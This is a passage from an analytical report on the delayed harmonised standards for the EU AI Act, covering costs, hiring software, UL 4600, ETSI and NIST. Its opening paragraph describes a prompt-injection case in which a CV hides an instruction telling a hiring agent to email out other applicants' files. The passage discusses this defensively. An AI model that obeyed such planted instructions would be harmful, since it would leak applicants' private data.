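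Security is harder to cover in general terms. Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the software to email out the other applicants' files. A ranking program can't send email, so the worst outcome is a bad ranking, but an agent that can might send the files. Nannini and colleagues therefore want the limits on an agent's access enforced outside the language model, where an instruction to the model can't override them.

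Security researchers have now classified the main attacks on agents, but their work came after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, and the January drafts did not reflect it. Delay helped here, because JTC 21 had still not finished the standard in July 2026 and could still add the attacks. A standard finished by the original deadline of April 2025 would almost certainly have missed them, and companies could have claimed a presumption of conformity without defending against them.

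Frequent updates create a different problem because the hiring company probably rents a general-purpose language model from a large AI developer. Under the Act, that developer has duties for the model, and the hiring company has separate duties for the system built on it. If the developer replaces the model, the ranking of applicants may change even though the hiring company has changed nothing.

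EN 18286 can deal with updates to another developer's model in the same way as planned retraining, if the company using the model covers them in its initial assessment. In that assessment, the company could commit to staying on one version of the model, running a fixed set of tests on each new version and switching only if the results stay within stated limits. This works if the developer announces its updates and keeps old versions available. Otherwise, the company may learn about a change only from its own monitoring.

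An agent can also change without an update, for example when its stored memories of past cases influence how it handles later ones. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Rewording EN 18286 would not change this, because the obligation comes from the Act itself.

### Durable wording and testable wording

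A standard that never mentions agents contains no requirements about them that could become outdated, but wording that general can also make a requirement impossible to meet. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Engineers cannot test every circumstance, and no system would maintain its performance in all of them.

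They argue that robustness has no fixed meaning until someone says what should stay stable and what it should withstand. They compare two systems that look almost alike. Both use the same broad type of neural network to find disease in medical images, and both are judged by how well they separate sick patients from healthy ones.

One system checks tissue samples for kidney cancer. Its developers feared deliberate tampering, so they tested it against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The developers of another system, which checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, worried about a change in patient population, so they trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Either set of tests would satisfy a clause that required only "appropriate robustness testing" for either system, so the tuberculosis developers could comply without ever testing their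 system on patients from another country.

The European Commission asked for standards that are both general and objectively verifiable. Its scientific service wanted a small number of requirements that would apply to all sectors and still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. In 2025 they found that JTC 21's programme included little that was specific to particular sectors.

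Bisconti and Galisai would leave error limits to each sector, but they argue, reasonably, that a general standard can still specify families of tests and the evidence that a provider must supply.

They also suggest how to make the general part stricter. A standard could require providers to run a model repeatedly under controlled variations, report how much the results differ, and give confidence intervals for every safety-related measurement. It could also refer to a library of stress tests that experts update periodically, so the tests can change without changing the duty to test.

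The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Both recommend general requirements supplemented by specific ones, and most of the specific ones are missing. JTC 21's drafts on vision and language divide the field by technology, so they don't settle what error rate is tolerable in hiring or in medicine. For cars, ISO is likewise putting general requirements in its new Part 2 and leaving the details for machine learning to later parts.

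The general layer could still be much more testable than it usually is. Suppose a committee wants pedestrian detectors to cope with bad weather. It could choose among these wordings:

- "The detector shall be robust to weather." This will never date, and no detector can clearly fail it.
- "The detector shall lose no more than 1% accuracy on the 2024 fog dataset." Anyone can check this, but developers will soon train their detectors to pass that one test.
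- "Before testing, the developer shall list the weather the car will meet and justify a limit on lost accuracy for each type. It shall report the results with their margin of error and repeat the tests whenever the model changes."

The last wording names no technique or number, so it should stay current for many years. A company can still fail it by leaving out fog or by missing its own limit. But a company can also set a lax limit and justify it badly, and two assessors may then disagree. ISO/PAS 8800 is closest to this wording. An assessor can use it to check whether a team did the work, but not to decide which of two cars is safer.

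For the specific layer, Tamponi and colleagues propose a living repository where the standards bodies would keep recommended tests for each use and companies could suggest new ones between official updates. This would address content age, since experts could replace a test within weeks. But if the repository is only advice, following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. If a cited standard required companies to use the repository's current recommendations, each new entry could shift the burden of proof in court without the Commission having checked it.

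## What the delay cost, and what haste would have cost

The late standards could cost companies money, leave people without legal protection, favour large companies over small ones and contribute to injuries. Only the cost to companies has an official estimate in euros, which is based on a small survey.

### Proving compliance without a standard

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated what compliance would cost if standards existed. For a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, it multiplied the hours each requirement would take by average wages.

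| Requirement | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Every provider of a high-risk system |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Every provider of a high-risk system |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Every provider of a high-risk system |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Only providers that don't already follow good practice |
| Human oversight | Up to about €8,000 a year | The company using the system |
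| Outside review of the documentation | €3,000–7,500 | Only providers that need an outside assessor |

The three costs that every provider faces add up to about €10,800. Companies do some of this work anyway, so the Commission put the extra cost at €6,000–7,000. For all high-risk systems, it estimated €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It also assumed that many of the standards would be available within three to four years, or by spring 2025.

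The standards were not available by November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus proposal, estimated that doing without them would raise costs by 34%, or €68–204 million a year. That is 15 to 45 cents for each person in the EU.

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. The survey drew 44 responses, and the percentages imply that at most 30 companies answered this question. A fifth expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission doesn't explain how it averaged these answers, but the result is exactly 34% if the top group counts as 80%, the other two groups as their midpoints, and the companies that gave no figure as zero. Leaving out those companies raises the average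 to 57% and the annual cost to €113–340 million.

Companies report much higher compliance costs. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI. Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of their managers' time. Legal technology companies reported €200,000–300,000 a year. These are total costs, most of which a standard would not remove. If the Commission's 34% applied to the legal technology companies, the missing standards would account for an extra €68,000–102,000 a year each. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI association. The companies also had an interest in giving high figures during a debate about delaying the law.

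Much of the gap between €7,000 and €200,000 probably comes from quality management. CEPS, the think tank that led the study behind the Commission's estimates, put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year (*Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act*, 2021). Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the Commission left this cost out because most AI companies already had such a system. A start-up without one could face initial costs roughly 30 to 50 times the official figure.

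CEPS also objected that the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had overstated the Act's cost by warning that it would exceed €30 billion by 2025. The Center had applied a worst-case rate of 17% to all AI spending, although CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk.

Because of the postponement, companies have not had to pay most of the extra 34%, but they have paid to prepare. Kilian and colleagues found that some growing start-ups had been adapting to the expected standards since mid-2023. Those start-ups may have to redo part of that work.

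The delay could still have further consequences in December 2027. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. To leave companies even six months, the Commission would have to cite the standards by early June 2027. At the pace of EN 18286, only drafts that entered enquiry by mid-June 2026 can meet that date. Of JTC 21's own unfinished drafts, only the one on logging had entered enquiry by then.

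### Radio equipment, medical devices and cement

Smith points to three earlier cases in which European companies had to manage without an up-to-date harmonised standard.

In the radio case, the EU adopted cybersecurity rules for internet-connected devices such as phones and baby monitors. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard can assess its own product, but without a cited standard it needs an outside assessor. Until the Commission cited EN 18031 in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for the expense of an outside assessment. The EU also postponed the rules by a year, to August 2025, to give the standards bodies more time.

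Under the AI Act, this problem affects mainly biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, because their providers can avoid an outside assessment only by following harmonised standards. The Commission estimated in 2021 that reviewing the documentation would cost €3,000–7,500 and auditing the quality system €1,000–2,000 a day, so an assessment with a five-day audit would cost roughly €8,000–17,500. A hiring-software company can assess itself with or without a standard, so it would not face this cost.

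When a new medical device law took effect before the matching standards did, manufacturers could follow "state-of-the-art" versions that the Commission had not yet cited. This gave them evidence of good practice but no presumption of conformity, and device approvals were still delayed.

Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe how this works for neural networks that inspect implants such as stents and pacemakers for defects. Regulators offer no comprehensive guidance on approving such networks, so manufacturers have to rely on general standards for quality, risk and software, along with older statistical methods. One common formula gives the number of defective items that an inspection system must catch without a single miss:

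*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Testing with 95% confidence that the system catches 99% of defects requires 299 defective samples. A factory that makes few defective pacemakers may take years to collect that many. Industry practice allows artificial defects if real ones are unavailable, but a network that finds scratches an engineer deliberately made may still miss the ones that occur in production.

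Cement manufacturers still had the old version of EN 197-1 while its revision continued for over a decade, so the delay mattered most for new kinds of cement. Smith reports that the industry had to find alternative approaches. One option under EU construction law is a European Technical Assessment, which is for an individual product that no harmonised standard fully covers.

The three cases show what companies did in the meantime but not how much they spent, because Smith gives no cost figures.

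### Hiring software during the 16-month delay

Under the original timetable, a company launching software to rank job applicants after 2 August 2026 would have had to check its training data for bias, keep logs and provide for human oversight. It now has until 2 December 2027. Discriminating is still illegal in the meantime, but a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to prove a case without the records the Act would have required.

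Suppose the software screens 10,000 people a month and wrongly rejects 1% of them, and the Act's requirements would have halved that rate. With the delay, the software would wrongly reject 50 more people a month, or 800 over 16 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

The effect can also outlast the postponement. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, listed high-risk systems that go on sale before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if their providers substantially modify them after that date. The Act always had such an exemption, but the new date extends it to another 16 months of products.

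| Software first sold in | Original law | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Exempt until its design changes significantly | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| January 2027 | Must comply from the start | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| January 2028 | Must comply from the start | Must comply from the start |

A company that lawfully sells even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model to new customers without additional obligations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a state employment service, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

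This gives the company a reason not to improve its software. If it finds in 2028 that the program ranks older applicants too low, a thorough redesign could end the exemption, while a small patch might not. The European Parliament and Council did not clarify how large a change has to be to end it.

It is hard to tell how much protection the original date would have given. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2025) found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The agency interviewed 38 people in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. The finding suggests that job applicants face risks now, but also that many companies would have complied badly in August 2026.

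Companies can still do useful work before the standards exist. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt an art installation's program for reading emotions from faces, another use the Act treats as high-risk. They assessed it with a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and found too little data on race and age to judge whether it was fair. After they changed the data and retrained the model, it was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They examined only two of the catalogue's six subjects, and passing does not prove compliance with the Act, but their result weakens the argument that companies could do little until the standards arrived.

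The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 staff paper that postponing the rules could delay the protection of fundamental rights, and called this "proportionate". It did not estimate how many people the delay would affect or how badly, although it valued the removal of one database registration duty at €148,500 a year. This is partly because data is lacking. The 2021 impact assessment noted that reliable evidence of harm from AI was scarce because nobody was monitoring it systematically. The postponed requirements include logs, monitoring after sale and procedures for reporting serious incidents, so the delay also postpones collection of the data needed to measure the harm it causes.

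### Small and large companies

A compliance bill of €100,000 a year comes to €5,000 per employee in a company of 20 people and €25 in a company of 4,000. Missing standards add to this imbalance, because each company then needs lawyers and engineers to work out its own way of showing compliance, and large companies often employ them already.

The interviews by Kilian and colleagues suggest that companies with experience of regulation, such as those in healthcare, adapt more easily, although the small ones still struggle. Education companies had no such experience. Some established healthcare and legal technology companies even expected regulation to increase customers' trust. Small companies also rarely took part in drafting the standards, and some called the discussions "one-sided".

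The Commission's consultation found a similar divide between large companies, which concentrated on changing the law, and small ones, which asked for guidelines, toolkits and subsidised assessments. A postponement helps both, but it doesn't give small companies the practical support they said they needed.

The delay may even favour established companies. A start-up that launches hiring software in January 2028 has to comply from its first sale, while a rival can keep selling its 2027 version without complying. The rival's advantage will shrink as its software ages, since a major upgrade would end the exemption. Nobody seems to have measured the overall effect on competition, and the interviews record only what companies expected, not sales they lost.

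### Injuries

The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how hard it is to connect an injury to missing guidance. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had repeatedly reclassified her and had not been designed to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers who follow the SOTIF method or ISO/PAS 8800 are supposed to look for this kind of gap.

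The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It did not attribute the death to a missing standard on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 would not have applied to the car, which was a prototype, because it covers series-production vehicles.

Publishing the standard earlier might have changed little even for production cars, since ISO lets each manufacturer choose its own error limits. Any estimate of the number of injuries caused by the delay would lack a sound basis.

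For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission expected its amendments to have no effect on safety, because the requirements would stay the same. It overlooked the extra year in which new products don't have to meet those requirements. Existing product safety laws still apply during that year, so the added risk may be small, but the Commission did not estimate it.

### The risks of a hasty standard

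A faster standard could also have done harm by spreading a poor method. The first Wi-Fi standard, which the engineering organisation IEEE published in 1997, included an encryption method called WEP. Researchers broke WEP in 2001 and the IEEE approved a replacement in 2004, but by then WEP was built into equipment all over the world. The American retailer TJX was still replacing it in 2005 when thieves got into its network, apparently through a shop's Wi-Fi. They stole data on at least 45 million payment cards.

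Following a standard can also give false assurance. The French company PIP filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone while the German assessor TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system, until French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. PIP deceived its auditors, so a premature standard was not to blame, but the case shows how little people can learn about a product from the certification of its maker's quality system. The same limit applies to EN 18286, the only cited AI standard.

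The Commission can also refuse to give a standard full legal effect. When it cited EN 18031 for radio equipment in January 2025, it attached restrictions. For example, a device that lets its owner go without a password is not presumed to meet the security requirement, even if it follows the standard. Manufacturers of such devices learned only about six months before the rules applied that they would need an outside assessor after all.

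The obvious quick option for the AI Act was to rely on existing international standards. According to the Joint Research Centre, these tend to have the same mismatch that led the Commission to reject ISO/IEC 42001, and citing them would have given that mismatch legal effect.

A rough calculation suggests that a flawed standard ready in August 2026 would do more good overall than a sound one ready in December 2027 only if it prevented at least 61% as much harm each month. This assumes that the flawed standard would take 41 months to replace, the same time EN 18286 took, and that the law would wait for the sound one. Over those 41 months, the flawed standard would protect people for the whole period and the sound one for the last 25 months.

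Systems that go on sale during the delay can stay outside the rules for years under the exemption for older products, which makes waiting look worse than this. The flawed standard also looks worse, because the presumption of conformity would require authorities to prove that companies following it don't comply.

The EU could also have let the requirements take effect on time without standards. The Commission estimated that this would have cost companies an extra €91–272 million over the 16 months.

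### The dispute over the postponement

Most of industry wanted more time. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* because the standards were coming too slowly to be useful by the deadline. Banks, which use high-risk AI to assess borrowers, also welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

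Small technology companies had the best case for delay. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* argues that large AI developers can absorb the burden but small companies cannot. The Alliance wanted enforcement against small companies to start no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards and guidance were ready. The EU chose a fixed date instead, which does not guarantee them those six months.

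According to the Commission's summary of its consultation, consumer associations argued that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. This is a good argument, because a company that prepared for August 2026 has spent money that its less careful competitors saved. If companies expect another postponement, fewer will prepare for December 2027. Trade unions opposed weakening the Act's protections and warned against amending it, according to the same summary. Their members are directly affected, since the listed high-risk uses include software for hiring, assessing and monitoring workers.

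Digital rights groups also objected. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the longer wait for important safeguards, though it welcomes the decision to keep the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening it. More support might have helped, but money and guidance could not have quickly produced accepted tests for robustness or bias.

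Academic critics disagree about what was wrong with the amendment. The Jacques Delors Centre, a policy research institute in Berlin, questions whether the Omnibus is merely technical, as the Commission presents it. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will face the same difficulties in December 2027, even with the standards in place.

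Industry's argument is convincing for accuracy, robustness and bias, where companies have no agreed test. It is much weaker for keeping logs, documenting a system and telling customers about its limits, which a company can do reasonably well without a standard. The EU postponed all of these requirements together, though it could have postponed only those that depend on unsettled tests.

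## Faster documents from standards bodies

The EU dealt with its late standards by changing the date of the law. Standards bodies have tried to publish sooner while keeping the committee and the vote. Some accept changes at any time or start from a finished text, and others publish an early version or put the fast-changing parts in a separate document.

### How UL 4600 works

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety of products that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving cars and trucks. Its publisher is UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE), a non-profit separate from the testing company UL Solutions.

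Under the standard, the developer makes a safety case, which claims that the vehicle is acceptably safe, divides that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with an argument and evidence. "We're standardizing the safety case," Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's lead technical contributor, told the trade magazine Mobility Engineering Technology in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard does not prescribe any sensor, algorithm or test.

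In a 2023 presentation that ULSE reported, Koopman gave the example of avoiding pedestrians. The car steers around the pedestrians it detects, and stops if it can't. Both actions depend on detection, so the developer needs a further claim about perception. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car steers around pedestrians it has detected | Simulations and tests on a closed track |
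| If it cannot steer around them, it stops | Braking tests on wet and dry roads |
| It detects pedestrians well enough | Rates of missed pedestrians and false detections, by day and by night |

The last row reflects an actual requirement. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined the version that went to the vote, a developer must support a claim of acceptable perception with at least the false negative and false positive rates. The developer may add other measures and can choose how to obtain the evidence.

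Each clause also lists "prompt elements", which are hazards and pitfalls to consider, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre fragments on fresh black asphalt. The standard grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and developers can leave out topics that don't apply to their vehicle. The prompts account for most of the first edition's 281 pages. They are also the main practical difference from ISO/PAS 8800, which relies on an assurance argument too but covers the AI in a vehicle rather than the whole vehicle.

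The development team assesses its own safety case, and then an independent assessor, who can work for the same company, checks it. In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman describes this second check as primarily an audit of whether the case is complete and traceable. The company receives no certificate and does not have to show the case to anyone else.

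### Three editions in three years

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2018 | UL holds an event that leads to the first discussions of a standard |
| 28 March 2019 | A draft exists, and UL is forming a panel to revise it |
| October 2019 | UL releases a draft for review |
| December 2019 | The voting draft is ready |
| 1 April 2020 | First edition |
| 15 March 2022 | Second edition, with changes to the rules on safety cases, risk assessment and sensors |
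| March 2023 | Third edition, which adds trucks |

The first edition of UL 4600 took at most 23 months from the first conversation. ISO/PAS 8800 took 39 months from registration and is more than 100 pages shorter. UL began the project with Edge Case Research, a small safety company where Koopman was chief technology officer. ULSE's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) shows that they had a draft before the panel formed. The 31-member panel then took about a year to revise and approve the draft, and received hundreds of comments in that time. ISO's report on automated driving, ISO/TR 4804, was also quick because it started from an existing draft.

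UL also saved time by leaving out the most difficult decisions. A committee that had to agree on how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect would probably have taken much longer.

### Changes at any time

UL 4600 is under "continuous maintenance", so people can ask for a change without waiting for a scheduled review. Under ULSE's procedures (2025), anyone can submit a proposal, which must contain the exact new wording and a reason for it. The committee's chair, usually a ULSE employee without a vote, then decides whether to send the proposal to a ballot, collect preliminary comments, pass it to a task group, hold it for a meeting or return it to the proposer.

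A ballot can last as little as 14 days. A proposal passes if most members return a ballot and at least two-thirds of the votes are in favour, not counting abstentions or objections unrelated to the proposal. The public can usually comment at the same time, and every relevant comment gets a written response. If the comments lead to a substantive change, members have at least four more weeks to reconsider their votes.

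A change therefore fails if more than a third of the voters oppose it. ULSE can also reject a proposal that it considers a serious safety hazard or a legal risk to itself, and nobody can appeal the rejection. People can submit proposals "at any time", but the chair can put a standard on a fixed revision cycle and hold late proposals until the next cycle.

ULSE can issue a provisional standard even faster in emergencies that threaten lives. Members vote for at least two weeks and then have at least one week to consider one another's comments, so a provisional standard could pass in about three weeks. There is no public review, no duty to resolve comments and no right to appeal. If members vote the proposal down, an oversight panel can issue it anyway. A provisional standard lasts at most two years, and ULSE must start the ordinary process within 45 days of approving it.

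ULSE's committees are more open than JTC 21. No interest group may hold more than half the seats, and ULSE aims for a third at most. A company normally has one vote. Consultants must disclose who pays for their participation, and each meeting report lists every attendee's employer. Joining is free, and registered users can read the standards online for free, according to ULSE (2026). CEN and CENELEC keep experts' employers secret, but UL's panel finished in two years even though it included people publicly identified with Uber, Intel, Nissan and the Center for Auto Safety.

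In 2020 UL expected to update the standard about once a year, and Koopman later expected a new edition every year or two. The first two updates roughly kept to that pace. Then the editions stopped. A catalogue entry, ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), still listed the third edition as the most recent in June 2026, 39 months after it came out. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, accredits ULSE's procedures.)

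The latest edition of UL 4600, the third, is about 17 months older than the text of ISO/PAS 8800. The standard's general method still applies, but its prompts can cover only hazards that someone has thought of. The third edition came out almost a year before DriveVLM, an early system that combined driving with language, so the panel had little reason to consider a car that obeys a dangerous spoken instruction.

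Continuous maintenance means no one has to wait for permission to revise a standard, but someone still has to write the proposals. Standards bodies may also keep standards stable partly on purpose. Koopman warned that frequent updates cause "churn" in safety cases, because developers have to rework finished arguments. UL 4600 reduces this problem by letting developers claim conformance with an older version for a reasonable period.

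### Criticism of UL 4600

Critics mainly object to what UL 4600 does not specify. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) faults it for giving neither benchmarks for road tests nor criteria for safety or performance. UL confirms that it omitted these deliberately and adds that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which Koopman co-wrote, identifies a deeper difficulty. Under UL 4600, "safe" means that the remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, which the developer writes. A company that promised to match the average human driver could conform to the standard, and so could one that promised to match a sober, attentive driver, which is a much harder target.

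The prompts limit this freedom somewhat, because a developer who ignores a relevant hazard leaves a visible gap. But an assessor who checks mainly for completeness may not challenge a weak target, and the public can't challenge it if the company keeps the case private. Koopman acknowledged in 2020 that when an assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

Carmakers have their own objections to outside assessment. In 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed a voluntary programme for automated vehicles that would require an independent party to assess the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents the industry, doubted that outside assessors could do this and asked for an objective standard against which manufacturers could certify their own vehicles. UL 4600 would be hard to use in this way, because a safety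 argument can't be measured as a braking distance can.

The best defence of UL 4600 is that a test of the finished car would miss too much. NHTSA (2020) argued that process standards help with rare situations and with reliability over a vehicle's life, which are difficult or impossible to check with a single test. This supports requiring a safety case, but it doesn't explain why the standard couldn't also set some minimum targets.

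Companies use UL 4600 voluntarily. According to ULSE, Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery trucks for retailers such as Walmart, built its safety case framework on the standard. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of crash rates between companies that follow UL 4600 and those that don't, so its effect on safety is unknown.

### ETSI's standard for AI security

ETSI is one of three European standards bodies, alongside CEN and CENELEC, and works mainly on telecommunications and computing. Companies can join it directly instead of going through a national delegation. An ETSI technical committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote by national standards bodies.

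The committee on securing AI used both procedures in turn, and it started from a text that the British government had already written.

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | British government publishes a draft code of practice on AI cybersecurity for comment |
| 31 January 2025 | Final British code |
| April 2025 | ETSI technical specification TS 104 223 |
| December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 |

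The specification appeared about eleven months after the British draft, and the European standard eight months later. Both contain 13 principles covering an AI system's life from design to disposal. The principles include tracking models and data as assets, securing the supply chain, documenting prompts, and monitoring the system's behavior. JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was still unfinished in July 2026.

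However, the two documents have different legal purposes. The Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, so EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirement. ETSI's committee also didn't have to match each clause to Article 15 or satisfy the Commission's checks.

Publishing the specification first gave companies a text to follow in April 2025, before the national bodies had voted on it. The committee can revise the specification without asking those bodies, but a revised European standard has to go through the enquiry and vote again.

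### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are proposed standards as complete as the agency can make them. NIST asks for suggestions, chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. Nobody outside NIST can block the draft until the agency submits it to a standards body, which can rewrite or reject it.

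NIST wanted to speed up the work and to involve people who rarely sit on standards committees. These aims partly conflict because each round of consultation takes time.

NIST offered four topics and chose two. One covers public documentation of datasets and AI models, and the other covers testing and evaluation. Comments on the testing outline from NIST (2025) were due by 12 September 2025, and comments on the documentation outline, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), were due by 17 October. A full draft on documentation came out in July 2026, 16 months after the project began, and was open for comment until 16 September. At the end of July, NIST was planning at least one more revision before submitting the draft to a standards body, and the testing document was still an outline.

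So far, NIST's zero-draft process has not been faster than a committee. JTC 21's working group needed about 13 months from the first evidence of drafting to agree on the text of EN 18286. A zero draft can still save time later if a committee accepts most of it, but NIST expects changes during formal standardisation. Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, treated the effect on speed as an open question in a 2026 presentation, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

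NIST also chose topics that already had a "science-backed body of work". Its draft on documentation lists the fields that a description of a dataset or model should or could contain, and its draft on testing will provide a general framework without focusing on specific methods. Neither draft would give JTC 21 the accepted robustness test it lacks. A ready-made draft helps most when a committee has too few people to write one, but much less when members disagree about a limit or nobody knows how to measure the property.

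AI writing tools are similarly limited. A language model could group the 2,000 comments on JTC 21's first trustworthiness draft by subject, find duplicates and suggest replies. But no published results seem to show whether AI tools have shortened a standards project. Even if AI had made the comment handling, editing and translation for EN 18286 instantaneous, the project would have been only about 7% shorter. Faster drafting could save more time, but the members would still have to agree on the text.

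### Whether a PAS saves time

A PAS, the ISO document that needs only a simple majority, gives engineers something to use while the committee works on a full standard. The SOTIF documents are the best test because ISO has completed both steps. ISO/PAS 21448 came out 22 months after the earliest known draft, and the full standard, ISO 21448, came out 64 months after that draft.

Nobody knows how long the committee would have taken to write the full standard directly. The table's figure of 45 months is an assumption, based on the longest time that ISO's 2024 rules allowed.

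| Route | First document | Full standard |
|---|---|---|
| PAS first, as happened | January 2019 | June 2022 |
| Full standard directly (assumed) | November 2020 | November 2020 |

On this assumption, publishing a PAS first gave engineers a document 22 months earlier but delayed the full standard by 19 months. The PAS was in use for almost 42 months. Publishing it first was the better choice if the PAS was at least 46% as useful as the full standard during that time (19 divided by 42, using unrounded figures).

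It probably passed that test for makers of emergency braking and driver assistance systems, which it was mainly written for. Developers of driverless cars would have done better with the direct route, because only the full standard covered their vehicles properly.

The assumed 19-month delay may also be an overestimate. The full standard is much longer and broader than the PAS, so much of the later work would have been necessary anyway. ISO/PAS 8800 took 129 days to go from a finished ballot draft to publication. If ISO/PAS 21448 took about as long, the extra balloting and publishing for the early version took roughly four months.

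The time saved also depends on starting the next document promptly. The committee had a draft standard ready for national voting two years after ISO/PAS 21448 came out. After ISO/PAS 8800, almost 22 months passed before the replacement projects entered the work programme. Engineers got ISO/PAS 8800 sooner than they would have got a full standard, but they may have to rely on it for six years.

### General standards and sector profiles

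Bisconti and Galisai's proposal to let each sector set its own error limits could also save time, because a committee could change a limit in a sector's "profile" without revising the general standard.

In this design, the general standard has marked places, called "hooks", where a profile adds its own targets. For example, a general standard on robustness could define tests of calibration and of performance on unfamiliar data. A profile for hospital triage would then set minimum rates for finding sick patients and clearing healthy ones, and specify how common the disease is among the people tested.

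That last detail matters a great deal. Suppose a system correctly identifies 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones:

| Share of patients who are sick | Sick patients found, per 10,000 tested | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |

The same accuracy could be acceptable in a specialist clinic but produce mostly false alarms in general screening. A general AI committee has no good basis for choosing the limit, but a group of doctors and device makers might have one.

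UL 4600 shows that a sector doesn't always need its own document. ULSE planned a separate standard for autonomous trucks, UL 4600-2, and formed a panel to write it. The members decided that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one, according to ULSE's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, so ULSE merged the panel with the one for UL 4600. ULSE's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the third edition covers trucks by adding examples. This gave manufacturers one document to follow and spared experts from sitting on two panels. A profile is more useful where the acceptable error differs sharply between sectors.

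Layers also create gaps. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the AI authority and a sector's authority may each assume that the other is checking a particular safeguard. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) shows how many authorities might be involved. In Ireland, ten agencies and departments supervise products under the 20 existing laws that the Act builds on, and nine more bodies protect fundamental rights.

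The speed of a layered system depends on how quickly a profile can change. To create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, a profile needs the same enquiry, vote and citation as any other harmonised standard. At the pace of EN 18286, changing a single limit would take almost a year after the committee agreed on the new number. A profile published as a PAS could change in about four months, but it would not shift the burden of proof.

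## Requirements set by governments and companies

Governments and companies can also write technical rules for AI without a consensus committee. The EU did so for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model that the hiring-software company rents. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of these models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with building biological weapons. The Act called for a code of practice to explain how to meet these requirements.

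### Writing the Code of Practice

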